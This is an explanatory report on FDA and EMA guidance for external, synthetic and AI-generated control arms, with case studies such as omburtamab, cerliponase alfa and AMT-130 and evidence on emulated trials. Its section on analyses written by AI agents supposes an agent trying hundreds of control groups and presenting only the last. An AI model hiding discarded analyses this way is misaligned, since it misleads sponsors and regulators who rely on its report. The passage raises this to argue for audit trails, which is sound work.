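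FDA wants the sponsor to choose the control group and the analysis before the trial begins, because a sponsor could otherwise make a drug look good by picking a control group that happened to do badly. The sponsor should list every data source it looked at, report any exploratory analyses, and explain why it chose one source and rejected the others. FDA also recommends an audit trail that records who accessed the data and what analyses they ran. It is particularly wary of controls from a finished trial whose outcomes the sponsor already knows, especially if those patients' results don't fit earlier experience.

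The sponsor has to show that the two groups are comparable in diagnosis, prognosis, other treatments, region and period of care. Whenever possible, the people who assess the outcomes should not know which patients took the drug. With outside controls, this may require a new, independent review of old scans.

FDA calls the choice of time zero a specific and difficult challenge. Its example is a cancer-style trial that counts survival from the moment a previous treatment fails. Suppose 100 patients reach that point, 20 die after one month while waiting for a new treatment, and the other 80 live for 12 months. If the treated group includes only people who survived long enough to start the new drug, its average survival is 12 months. A control group that includes everyone has an average of

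(20 × 1 + 80 × 12)/100 = 9.8 months.

The drug appears to add 2.2 months even if it does nothing. Statisticians call the waiting period "immortal time" because nobody in the treated group could have died during it. The problem is easier to avoid when follow-up starts at a clear event that leads straight to treatment, such as a stroke, but a slowly worsening condition often has no such event.

FDA considers external controls unlikely to show credibly that a drug works in many situations, and says that sponsors should then choose another design, even if the disease is rare. It recommends against using external controls to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one. External controls are most suitable when the drug has a large effect on an outcome that almost never improves without treatment. For example, tumours rarely shrink untreated, so FDA often accepts shrinkage as the outcome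 of a cancer trial with no control group. The nerve disease is a poor candidate by this standard because 28% of the trial's patients would have remained stable without the drug.

US regulations allow historical controls in the "adequate and well-controlled" investigations that the law generally requires for approval. The difficulty is showing that a particular control group is good enough.

Europe has no specific guidance on external controls yet. In May 2026, EMA adopted a concept paper outlining plans for a longer "reflection paper". The reflection paper will cover when external controls are appropriate as main or supporting evidence, and the minimum requirements for using them. It will also discuss estimands, the use of emulated trials to align the treated and control groups, and the difference between comparisons planned in advance and those made once results are known. EMA intends to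 define "external control", "synthetic data" and "digital twins", which sponsors currently use in different ways.

### Alternatives to animal tests

FDA has moved faster on computer models that replace animal tests. In March 2026, FDA issued a draft on validating "new approach methodologies", or NAMs. The term covers tests on human cells, small laboratory models of organs, computer simulations and some studies in simpler animals such as zebrafish. The draft has four principles:

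- **Context of use:** the sponsor defines the method's regulatory purpose.
- **Human biological relevance:** the sponsor shows how the method can assess toxicity in people.
- **Technical characterisation:** the method is robust and gives reliable, reproducible results.
- **Fitness for purpose:** the results help FDA to make a decision.

Suppose a developer uses a computer model to predict whether the nerve drug will damage the liver. The context of use might be deciding which liver tests the first volunteers need. To show relevance, the developer could test the model on drugs whose effects on human livers are known. According to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*, a method is also fit for purpose if it fills a gap that traditional studies leave, such as toxicity that occurs in humans but not in animals. The draft guidance gives general principles but no standards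 for particular methods.

In September 2026, FDA (2026) announced a rule that replaces "animal tests" and similar terms in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The new term includes computer models, tests on cells and traditional animal studies. Congress had made this change in the underlying law in 2022, but the regulations still implied that only animal studies were acceptable. FDA launched its database of alternative methods at the same time, with 25 examples.

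### Does the rule let simulation replace efficacy trials?

The rule concerns the safety evidence a sponsor needs before giving a drug to people. FDA states that the rule does not change evidentiary standards. A sponsor that simulates toxicity instead of testing it on animals still has to run clinical trials to show that the drug works.

The rule does not change the requirement for clinical evidence of effectiveness, which comes from a separate part of the law. A model can help assess efficacy before a trial, for example by showing whether a drug should reach its target, without replacing the trial. The rule is easy to misread because FDA defines new approach methodologies as methods for assessing "safety, efficacy, and quality".

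The rule also changes less in practice than its wording might suggest, because FDA let the diabetes simulator replace animal trials in 2008, when the regulations still referred to animal tests.

In June 2026, FDA also revised its draft guidance on how sponsors can demonstrate effectiveness. According to *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, the draft focuses on when one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation, together with confirmatory evidence, can be enough. A simulation might conceivably contribute to the confirmatory evidence, but it cannot be the clinical investigation because nobody in a simulation takes the drug.

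A study with a synthetic control arm treats real patients, unlike a fully simulated trial, so it can qualify as a clinical investigation if FDA accepts the comparison as well controlled.

### Which documents are final?

| Issuer | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | AI models in decisions about drugs | Draft since January 2025 |
| FDA | Externally controlled trials | Draft since February 2023 |
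| FDA | Physics-based and mechanistic models for devices | Final since November 2023 |
| ICH and FDA | M15, models in drug development | Final since 2026 |
| FDA | Validating alternatives to animal tests | Draft since March 2026 |
| FDA | Rule on nonclinical tests | Issued in September 2026, not yet in effect |
| EMA | External controls | Concept paper only, adopted in May 2026 |

Three entries are marked as drafts because FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version of any of them from January to 20 October 2026. M15 took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. EMA planned to discuss a draft of its reflection paper in the last quarter of 2026, consult the public for three months, and adopt a final version by the second quarter of 2027.

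The September rule is open for public comment until 7 December 2026 and will take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest, according to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), an article by a campaign group. If FDA receives significant objections, it will withdraw the rule and start the slower standard procedure, for which it has already published a matching proposal. Congress may also require the change through the FDA Modernization Act 3.0. The Senate and the House have passed separate versions of the bill but have not yet agreed on one text.

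It is hard to predict when FDA will finalize the AI draft. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left in 2026. Tala Fakhouri, whom FDA had named as a contact for the draft, told Bilodeau that it was "unclear now" who was leading AI efforts across the agency. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority.

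Final guidance would not bind sponsors either. FDA's guidance describes its current thinking, and a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the law. Sponsors can still use even a draft to anticipate reviewers' likely questions, although those questions may change by the time a trial ends.

### Generated patients

The guidance fits some kinds of control group better than others. The table shows how three of the documents seem to apply to a drug trial.

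| Control group | FDA's draft on external controls | FDA's draft on AI | EMA's planned paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry patients as the only controls | Covered | Covered if an AI model selects or weights them | Covered |
| Digital twins as the only controls | Apparently not covered | Covered | Unclear until EMA defines the term |
| Generated patients as the only controls | Apparently not covered | Apparently covered | Unclear until EMA defines the term |
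| Generated patients added to randomised controls | Not covered | Apparently covered | Not covered |

FDA's draft on external controls defines the control group as "a group of people" from outside the trial and focuses on data from individual patients. Generated patients do not fit this definition because they are not people, and neither do digital twins, which are predictions about people in the treated group. Many of the draft's requirements would also make little sense for generated records, since nobody can review a generated patient's scans again or find out why that patient missed a visit. A reviewer could make these checks on the real patients whose data were used to build the generator, but FDA does not discuss how.

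FDA's draft guidance on AI is broad enough to cover generators, because they are AI models that produce data for a regulatory decision. However, its tests mainly suit models whose predictions can be compared with observed results. A generated patient has no real counterpart, so the sponsor can only compare groups of generated and real patients, and close resemblance between groups is not enough to validate the generator. FDA asks sponsors to explain how they estimated uncertainty. A careful reviewer could use that request to ask how often the generator's 95% intervals contain the true value, but the draft includes no specific test for this.

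The largest gap in guidance concerns completing a control group that recruited too slowly, which is the use that developers of generated patients promote most. FDA's draft on external controls excludes designs that add outside data to a randomised control group. EMA's planned paper will exclude them too, but EMA says it is developing other documents that will cover them. FDA's January 2026 draft on Bayesian methods is a natural place for advice on borrowing real outside controls. For generated controls, sponsors have only the general frameworks for AI and modelling.

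Device makers have even less guidance. The 2023 device guidance excludes standalone machine learning, and the AI draft is about drugs. FDA suggests the draft's recommendations may also be relevant to devices used with drugs, but otherwise refers device makers to device guidance. A company that wants to test a new heart valve against an AI-generated control arm would have to adapt principles from both the 2023 guidance and the AI draft.

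### Analyses written by AI agents

If an AI agent assembles a control arm but the finished analysis is an ordinary regression, the analysis contains no AI model, and a sponsor could argue that FDA's draft guidance on AI does not apply to it.

The draft probably covers an AI agent that decides which patients count as controls. FDA defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and such an agent fits that definition. The draft excludes AI that only improves efficiency, such as a tool for writing up a submission, provided that it does not affect the reliability of a study's results. Choosing the controls can affect that reliability, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

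Even if the draft applies, step 4 fits awkwardly. FDA may ask how the developer trained the model, on what data, and how well it performs on independent tests. A sponsor that uses a commercial language model usually cannot describe its training data. The sponsor could report how often the agent gets similar analyses right, but a reviewer could not tell from a 95% success rate whether this particular control arm is among the 5% that are wrong. The reviewer therefore also needs evidence about the analysis itself.

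Both M15 and the AI draft call for checks that "user-generated" code is free of errors. The term presumably includes code that a user's agent wrote, although neither document says so. These checks are a form of verification and can miss a specification error, such as starting follow-up at diagnosis for registry patients but at the first dose for trial patients. FDA's advice on time zero covers this mistake, but a reviewer has to apply it to the agent's choices.

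If a person reviews the agent's work, FDA wants the sponsor to evaluate how well the person and the AI perform together. For a control arm, this could mean measuring how many errors the reviewer catches. FDA does not explain how to do this for a statistical analysis. It may face the same question, because in December 2025 it announced plans to use AI agents to support its own reviews of new products.

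AI agents also make it harder to enforce the advice to plan the analysis in advance. A statistician might try a handful of control groups before writing the protocol, but an agent could try hundreds overnight and present only the last one. The audit trail in FDA's draft on external controls would reveal this if it recorded every query and discarded analysis. If the agent had seen the registry's outcomes before the protocol was written, the analysis would not be planned in advance, even if the sponsor signed the protocol before the first patient enrolled.

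## What happened when decisions relied on external controls?

*Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared randomised trials with studies that used historical controls, which are external controls from an earlier period. It covered six therapies studied both ways, including coronary artery surgery and blood thinners after a heart attack. Of the 56 studies with historical controls, 44 (79%) found the new therapy better, compared with 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of study, but historical controls generally did worse than randomised ones. Adjusting for recorded differences in prognosis, where possible, hardly changed the results.

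Sacks and colleagues thought that some of the randomised trials were too small to detect a useful benefit, which may explain part of this gap. Small trials cannot explain the gap for cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, in oesophageal cancer. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* cites a 1996 analysis that pooled each kind of study separately. Studies with historical controls gave an odds ratio of 0.32, where 1 means no effect and lower values favour the drug. Randomised trials gave 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.22, which rules out a benefit close to that size.

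Non-randomised studies sometimes agree with randomised ones. *Using Multiple Types of Studies in Systematic Reviews of Health Care Interventions* collected 49 comparisons of randomised and non-randomised controlled studies. The two designs gave similar effects in 53% of the comparisons, clearly different ones in 35% and mixed results in the rest. "Non-randomised" is a broader category than "externally controlled", so these figures may make external controls look more reliable than they are. A sponsor with a single comparison also cannot tell which of these groups it belongs to.

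### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s and 1990s, oncologists gave some women with high-risk breast cancer enough chemotherapy to destroy their bone marrow, then restored it with the women's own stored cells. Peters, Ross and colleagues (1993) treated 85 women whose cancer had spread to at least ten lymph nodes. After two and a half years, 72% were alive and free of cancer, compared with between 38% and 52% of similar patients from three other trials.

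The same research group then led a randomised trial of 785 women, which Peters, Rosner and colleagues reported in 2005. Half received the high dose with a transplant, and half a lower dose of the same drugs. After five years, 61% of the high-dose group and 58% of the lower-dose group were free of cancer, a difference that chance could easily explain. In both groups, 71% were alive. The high-dose treatment killed 33 women, and the lower dose killed none. Meanwhile, thousands of women had received transplants outside trials.

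The randomised controls did better after five years than the outside controls had after two and a half. Candidates for a transplant had to be fit, and doctors scanned them for hidden spread, so they probably had a better prognosis than other women with the same number of affected lymph nodes. The randomised controls also received the lower dose, which may have helped, because the outside controls had not received it. Either way, most of the apparent 20-point benefit did not come from the transplant.

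### Omburtamab and the German registry

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that occasionally returns in the brain or the membranes around it. Y-mAbs Therapeutics developed omburtamab, a radioactive antibody that doctors infuse into the fluid around the brain. In a trial at one New York hospital, 94 children received it between 2004 and 2018, and 54% were alive three years after their relapse. The trial had no control group, so Y-mAbs built one from a German childhood cancer registry.

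According to The Cancer Letter's *ODAC considers the first application based wholly on RWE methodology* (2022), Y-mAbs reported that treated children died at 58% of the rate of the registry children (hazard ratio 0.58). The 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 1.09 included 1, so the reduction was not statistically significant. Y-mAbs called it clinically meaningful and asked for full approval.

FDA's reviewers presented their objections to the agency's cancer drug advisers in slides that begin with *FDA Introductory Comments* (Barone, 2022). The trial and registry groups had received different care. In the trial, 95% of the children had radiation to the whole brain and spine before omburtamab. None of the registry children did, and the registry had no details of the type or dose of radiation they received instead. In an earlier study from the same New York hospital, 13 of 16 children who had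 radiation to the whole brain and spine were alive at last contact, compared with none of the 13 who did not have it. That study was small and not randomised either, but a difference of this size could account for the entire benefit Y-mAbs attributed to its drug.

Survival in the registry also varied widely depending on which children counted as controls. Median survival after relapse was 10 months among those who had received any treatment, 17 months among those who had radiation and at least one other treatment, and 30 months among those who had radiation, surgery and chemotherapy. Some of this increase is probably immortal time, since a child has to live long enough to receive three treatments. The same problem affected the trial, where children waited a median of 3.1 months for their first dose of omburtamab.

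The reviewers corrected for these problems one after another.

| FDA's analysis | Trial patients | Registry patients | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation and at least one other treatment, with propensity score weighting | 77 | 34 | 0.62 (0.32–1.20) |
| Only registry patients who relapsed in the same era as the trial | 77 | 17 | 0.91 (0.41–2.02) |
| Trial patients' survival counted from the first dose of omburtamab | 77 | 17 | 1.02 (0.48–2.16) |
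| Only patients who had radiation, surgery and chemotherapy | 63 | 12 | 1.05 (0.45–2.45) |

The apparent benefit disappeared, but most of the data were also lost, leaving an interval from 0.48 to 2.16. That range is compatible with a drug that halves the death rate or one that doubles it. The analyses show that the original result depended on which German children the company compared its patients with, but they do not show that omburtamab is useless. No analysis could correct for the missing radiation.

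Other evidence might still have supported approval. FDA had told Y-mAbs that it needed data on tumour shrinkage, but the New York trial had not collected them routinely. A second trial did, but 30 of its 50 children had no visible disease in the brain at the start. Y-mAbs counted four confirmed responses among the other 20. FDA accepted none of them as clear evidence, partly because some of the children had recently had other treatment and the specialists who read the scans disagreed.

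In October 2022, the advisers voted 16 to 0 that Y-mAbs had not shown that omburtamab improves survival. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) lists the differences in treatment and the lack of clear responses as the main reasons. David Harrington, a statistician on the panel, said he looks for robustness in such studies: "if you go at it several different ways, do the results hold up?" The omburtamab results did not hold up in this way. Later that year, FDA declined to approve the drug, and the European regulator also turned it down, as Pink Sheet's *ODAC Applauds Effort, But Votes Against Y-mAbs’ I-Omburtamab In Neuroblastoma* notes.

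A year later, the same committee backed a different neuroblastoma drug, eflornithine, by 14 votes to 6, and FDA approved it that December. Cobb and Goldberg (2023), in *ODAC votes to recommend neuroblastoma drug for first-ever approval*, report that the drug's external control used individual patients' data from another trial. That trial had tested the standard immunotherapy that the eflornithine patients had already completed, so the two groups' care was much more similar than in the omburtamab comparison. Both cases involved the same disease, committee and general design, which suggests that the advisers were judging the particular controls rather than external controls in general.

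Investigators have also turned to external controls after a randomised comparison failed. DCVax-L is a personalised vaccine for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Its randomised phase 3 trial missed its planned goal of delaying tumour growth. The investigators then reported that vaccinated patients lived longer than patients from outside the trial. *DCVax-L Vaccination in Patients with Glioblastoma* argues that this comparison can generate hypotheses but does not provide high-quality evidence.

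### Why cerliponase alfa persuaded FDA

CLN2 disease is a rare inherited disorder in which children lack an enzyme that their nerve cells need. Symptoms usually start between ages 2 and 4. The children lose the ability to speak and walk, then go blind, and most die between 8 and 15. BioMarin's drug cerliponase alfa replaces the enzyme and is given through a device in the skull. FDA approved it in 2017 based on data from 24 treated children and a European registry of untreated ones.

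*Brineura (cerliponase alfa)* (Hart, 2018), a talk by one of the drug's FDA reviewers, describes serious flaws in the registry. The trial scored each child every eight weeks, but the registry had no fixed schedule, and the gap between its scores ranged from 2 to 62 months. Some registry scores came from old medical records or interviews with parents. The two studies also used different versions of the scale. Of the 42 untreated children, 25 were born before 2000, compared with none of the treated children.

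FDA and BioMarin worked through these problems during the review.

- **Different scales.** FDA would have preferred the trial's assessors to rescore videos of the registry children, but this was not feasible. Instead, a developer of the registry's scale scored 36 videos of 12 trial patients, and the reviewers compared the results with the trial's own scores. They could not establish that the language scores were comparable, so they used only the motor scores.
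- **Small differences in scoring.** The main outcome was a lasting loss of two points on the three-point motor scale, or a score of zero. Two points separate a child who walks normally from one who needs help to walk, so assessors are unlikely to disagree by that much.
- **Irregular visits.** When a registry child had no recent score, the analysts carried the last one forward. Children with CLN2 disease get worse, so this makes the untreated group look healthier than it was and works against the drug.
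- **Short follow-up.** BioMarin first submitted 48 weeks of data. FDA based its analysis on 96.

According to BioMarin's account in *Brineura for the Treatment of the CLN2 Form of Batten's Disease* (Jacoby, 2018), the company added a second group of untreated children, from North America, whose disease progressed much like that of the Europeans. It also found that the rate of progression did not depend on when a child was diagnosed. That makes the difference in birth dates less worrying. In neuroblastoma, by contrast, survival had improved over the same decades.

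A matched analysis paired 17 treated children with 17 untreated children of similar age, genotype and starting motor score. The table shows how many avoided a major loss of movement.

| Follow-up | Untreated | Treated | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 weeks | 13 (76%) | 16 (94%) | 18 points (−19 to 51) |
| 72 weeks | 11 (65%) | 16 (94%) | 29 points (−7 to 61) |
| 96 weeks | 6 (35%) | 16 (94%) | 59 points (24 to 83) |

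The one treated child counted as a failure left the trial early. At 48 weeks, the comparison was inconclusive. By 96 weeks, only a very large hidden difference between the groups could have explained the result without a drug effect. Even if the treated children had been healthy enough that 70% would have kept their function without the drug, twice the registry rate, the chance of at least 16 of 17 doing so would still be only about 2%.

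Treated children also declined more slowly on the full scale, which includes language. They lost an average of 0.27 points every 48 weeks, while untreated children lost 2.12, according to Medical Xpress' *AAN* (2018), a summary of the published trial.

Peto and Pike thought historical controls could be enough in this situation. Their 1976 paper, *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, gives the example of a treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Cerliponase alfa does not cure CLN2 disease, but it kept nearly all of the children in the trial walking or crawling, while about two-thirds of similar untreated children had a major decline.

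FDA limited its approval of cerliponase alfa to what the comparison could support, which was slowing the loss of walking or crawling in children aged three and over. It made no claim about language. In 2024, FDA extended the approval to younger children after a further study, according to NINDS's *Cerliponase alfa (Brineura®)*. Later evidence also relies on non-randomised controls. *Real-world clinical outcomes of patients with CLN2 disease treated with cerliponase alfa* (Schulz, Schwering and colleagues, 2025) matched children who received the drug outside trials with untreated children from a registry. An external control therefore convinced regulators, but the drug has not undergone the kind of independent test that bone marrow transplants failed.

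### AMT-130 for Huntington's disease

uniQure's gene therapy AMT-130 falls between these cases. Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys nerve cells, and no approved drug slows it. Surgeons deliver AMT-130 into the brain once, in a virus that carries instructions for reducing production of the harmful protein.

Two outcomes matter in this case. The cUHDRS is a composite score that combines movement, thinking and daily function. Total Functional Capacity (TFC) covers work, finances, chores and self-care. TFC is one component of the cUHDRS, so the two results are not independent.

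The US study began by randomly assigning 16 patients to the therapy and 10 to a sham procedure, and four of the sham patients switched to the therapy after about a year (uniQure, 2026). A control group this small, which loses patients after a year, cannot show what happens over three or four years. The company therefore used propensity scores to match its patients with people from Enroll-HD, a large study that follows Huntington's patients over time, and compared the two groups.

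In September 2025, uniQure announced that 12 patients on the high dose had declined 75% more slowly than the matched controls over 36 months. A year later, uniQure (2026) reported on 15 patients at 36 months and 12 at 48 months. The 1,337 matched controls for the high-dose group came from a newer release of the Enroll-HD data.

| Follow-up | High-dose patients | Enroll-HD release | Slowing on composite score | Slowing on functional score |
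|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months (reported 2025) | 12 | Earlier | 75% (p = 0.003) | 60% (p = 0.033) |
| 36 months (reported 2026) | 15 | Updated | 80% (p = 0.005) | 67% (p = 0.011) |
| 48 months | 12 | Updated | 44% (p = 0.144) | 61% (p = 0.008) |
| 48 months, post hoc | 12 | Earlier | 54% (p = 0.041) | 68% (p = 0.001) |

uniQure describes most of these p-values as "nominal", which means that they make no allowance for the other tests the company ran.

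The last two rows use the same 12 patients. On the composite score, they lost an average of 0.90 points in four years, while the updated controls lost 1.61. The slowing is therefore

1 − 0.90/1.61 = 44%.

A 54% slowing means the earlier controls must have lost about 0.90/(1 − 0.535) = 1.94 points. Switching to a different release of the registry changed the estimated benefit from about 1.0 points to 0.7 and moved the p-value across the usual 0.05 threshold.

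That threshold makes the two results look more different than they are. A difference of 0.71 points with a p-value of 0.144 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.7. The earlier release gives an interval from about 0 to 2. Both intervals are wide because only 12 patients received the treatment.

### The argument about dropout

uniQure believes that the updated controls make AMT-130 look worse than it is. By 48 months, 53% of their data were missing, and the company found that people who left Enroll-HD had been declining faster than those who stayed, which would make the remaining controls look too healthy.

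A rough calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose the loss of 1.61 points describes only the 47% who were still in the study. For all the controls together to have lost 1.94 points, as in the earlier release, the missing 53% must have lost x points, where

0.47 × 1.61 + 0.53x = 1.94.

This gives x ≈ 2.2, so the people who left would have had to decline about 40% more than those who stayed. That is plausible, but nobody measured it. If uniQure's statistical model already partly accounted for dropout, there would be less left to correct.

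The controls' results over time support the company. They lost 1.39 points in the first three years, an average of 0.46 a year, and then only 0.22 in the fourth. Huntington's disease does not normally slow down, so a change in who remained in the group is a likely explanation.

The treated patients' results are harder to explain in this way. In the 2025 announcement, the high-dose group had lost 0.38 points by 36 months. By 48 months, apparently the same 12 people had lost 0.90, so they declined more in the fourth year than in the first three combined. Dropout from Enroll-HD doesn't affect this figure. The treatment may be wearing off on some measures, or a few patients may have had a bad year, which is enough to move an average of 12. The group's functional score barely changed in the fourth year, so the decline came mainly from movement and thinking.

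The 12 low-dose patients offer a comparison that does not use the registry. After 48 months, they had lost 1.94 points on the composite score, about 1 point more than the high-dose group. If the low dose does nothing, these patients show how the trial's participants would have fared untreated, and their decline is closer to that of the earlier controls than the updated ones. On the functional score, however, the low-dose patients lost 0.70 points and the updated controls lost 0.94, which suggests either that the low dose works or that the trial's patients had a better prognosis. Both dose groups were also very small, and investigators did not randomise all the patients between them.

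Expectations may also have affected the scores. People who know they have had brain surgery for their disease may try harder on tests or describe their daily lives more hopefully, while registry participants have no such reason to. Expectations do not affect the level of neurofilament light, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. This level usually rises as Huntington's disease progresses. It was 6% below its starting value at 36 months and 4% above it at 48 months, which is mildly encouraging, although the figures come from 14 and 11 patients.

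### FDA's changes of position

In late 2024, uniQure said FDA had agreed that comparing patients given AMT-130, its Huntington's treatment, with an external control group of patients from outside the trial could support an application for accelerated approval. In November 2025, after the 36-month results, the company said FDA no longer considered the external control adequate. HDBuzz, a news site written by Huntington's researchers, dates a further setback to March 2026 in *AMT-130 at Four Years*. FDA now wanted a new phase 3 trial in which control patients would have sham surgery, according to BioSpace's *REGENXBIO’s Hunter Rejection Hinged on Inadequate Controls, Surrogate Endpoint*. Around the same time, FDA rejected REGENXBIO's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare childhood disease, partly because the company's external controls "lack the comparability" with its trial patients.

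In June 2026, FDA reversed its position on AMT-130 again and accepted the 36-month data from 12 patients as the main basis for an application. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, linked the decision to the departures of FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who had led its work on gene therapies. The disputed evidence had not changed. FDA had known about the 12 patients and their matched controls since 2025, and the 48-month results came out three months after the reversal. The disagreement was over how much uncertainty to accept for a fatal disease with no treatment.

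uniQure applied for approval in the US and the UK in September 2026, before it announced the 48-month results. They were not part of the application. When the company did announce them, it lost about a billion dollars in market value in a day, as Bell (2026), in *UniQure tumbles with latest data for Huntington’s gene therapy*, reported.

FDA has accepted the application for priority review and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. It tentatively plans to consult outside advisers in public, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. uniQure also plans a confirmatory trial of about 200 people. According to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026), the trial will randomise two people to AMT-130 for each one who receives standard care, and compare their functional scores after 36 months. Recruitment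 has not begun, so results cannot arrive before about 2030, long after FDA's decision.

Randomisation will remove the argument over which release of Enroll-HD to use. But if the control patients have no sham surgery, everyone will know who received the therapy, so expectations will still have an effect. Dropout could also remain a problem if disappointed controls leave the trial.

### Lessons for generated patients and digital twins

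The control groups in all of these decisions consisted of real outside patients, not generated patients or digital twins, so the cases cannot show how often those methods fail. The closest example to a commercial synthetic control arm is the one that the data company Medidata helped build for MDNA55, a glioblastoma drug. In *Incorporating External Control Arm in MDNA55 Recurrent Glioblastoma Registration Trial*, Davi, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) weighted real patients from a registry to resemble those in a phase 2 trial, and wanted FDA to consider a similar control group for phase 3.

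Some of these problems would also affect AI-generated controls, because the models learn from the same registries. No child generated from the German neuroblastoma records would have had radiation to the whole brain and spine. Dropout would affect digital twins based on Enroll-HD, because a model that learned mainly from people who stayed for four years would probably predict too slow a decline. The model's developer would also have to choose between releases of the data, as uniQure did.

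Modelled controls could also make such errors harder to find. FDA's reviewers tested the omburtamab result by removing children who had relapsed too early and by changing time zero, which required each child's dates, treatments and survival. A generated dataset would support the same checks only if the generator had preserved the relationships among them.

The video study comparing the two cerliponase alfa scales also needed real children, so a developer would have to establish that the measurements match before training a generator.

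When a trial has its own controls, outside data can also be used to check them. Peto and Pike suggested using earlier patients to check surprising results from randomised trials. If a drug appears to work but the randomised controls fared much worse than similar patients usually do, the result is probably a fluke. Predictions from digital twins could be used in the same way. If the randomised controls lost 15 points when their twins predicted a loss of 11, an investigator would have reason to consider whether bad luck, a change in care or a fault in the model explained the difference before believing the drug's apparent benefit.

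## How well do simulated trials predict real ones?

Researchers can only find out how often a method is wrong by applying it to many trials and comparing its answers with the randomised results. They have done this most thoroughly for emulated trials, which analyse real patient records according to a randomised trial's protocol. Developers of physics-based simulations have usually compared them with only a few trials, and AI companies have mostly offered short lists of forecasts.

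The track record of emulated trials is relevant to synthetic control arms, even though emulated trials involve no simulation. Both methods usually rely on propensity scores to make groups exchangeable, so they can fail for the same reasons.

### RCT-DUPLICATE

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, the team searched up to three databases for people who had just started one of the two treatments. It applied the trial's entry criteria as far as the claims allowed, then matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics. The team registered every protocol before comparing outcomes.

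The team chose trials that claims data could plausibly reproduce, so the results reflect favourable conditions. The databases had to record the outcome and the main confounders and contain enough patients.

| Measure of agreement | All trials | 16 closely copied trials | 16 other trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
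| Claims estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Even a perfect method would not score 100% on the last two measures. If both studies estimated the same effect without bias and with equal precision, the claims estimate would fall inside the trial's interval about 83% of the time, and the difference between the two estimates would be statistically insignificant 95% of the time. The closely copied trials come near those percentages. But the team defined a "close" copy only after running the emulations, so knowing which ones had agreed could have influenced the definition.

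Correlation also misses consistent errors, such as hazard ratios that are all 20% too low. Individual trials show more clearly what a sponsor would have seen. In the next table, a ratio below 1 favours the drug being tested.

| Trial | Claims, before matching | Claims, after matching (95% interval) | Randomised trial (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.63 | 0.83 (0.73–0.95) | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) |
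| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 0.65 | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04–1.23) | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) |

Before matching, the two diabetes drugs seemed to prevent more than a third of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Matching removed most of the exaggeration for EMPA-REG but only about half of it for SAVOR-TIMI, a trial in which the drug had no benefit. In both cases, an analyst with only the claims data would have had a well-balanced comparison and a narrow confidence interval. For IMPACT, the claims analysis showed significant harm, but the trial showed a significant benefit.

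### Why some emulations fail

In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard and colleagues reanalysed 29 of the pairs and found that three features of the trials explained much of the disagreement.

- **Treatment that starts in hospital.** Insurance claims do not show which drugs a patient receives there, so the emulation misses the start of treatment.
- **Patients who must stop an existing medicine on entering the trial.** Doctors rarely impose this in ordinary care. Many people in IMPACT were already taking three drugs for their lungs, and those assigned to two had to give one up. The trial therefore partly measured the effect of withdrawing a drug.
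- **A benefit that takes time to appear.** Patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants do, so fewer of them reach the point where it helps.

In each case, the emulation estimates the effect of a treatment plan that differs from the trial's. The estimate may be correct for that plan, but it is the wrong number for a sponsor who needs the trial's estimand.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, looked more widely. They found 106 pairs of emulations and trials in 49 studies, with 29 of the pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was only 0.58, and 79% of the differences were small enough to be chance. Among 62 closer copies, the figures were 0.83 and 87%. (These numbers include a July 2026 correction, which fixed data errors but barely changed the results.)

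On average, the emulations' ratios were 97% of the trials' ratios, so the errors nearly cancelled across all the pairs. But 41% of the individual estimates were off by 20% or more, and a sponsor with one control arm has no other estimates to offset its error. Some causes were obvious in advance. For example, two studies emulated trials in which 66% of patients were men, using data in which about 99% were men, and both agreed poorly with the trials.

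Nearly all of these emulations began after the trial's results were published. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so researchers could have adjusted an analysis until it matched the trial, or left a poor match unpublished. Wang, Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial. Those studies markedly exaggerated survival benefits, but they were ordinary observational studies, so the gap may reflect weaker design as well as the lack of hindsight.

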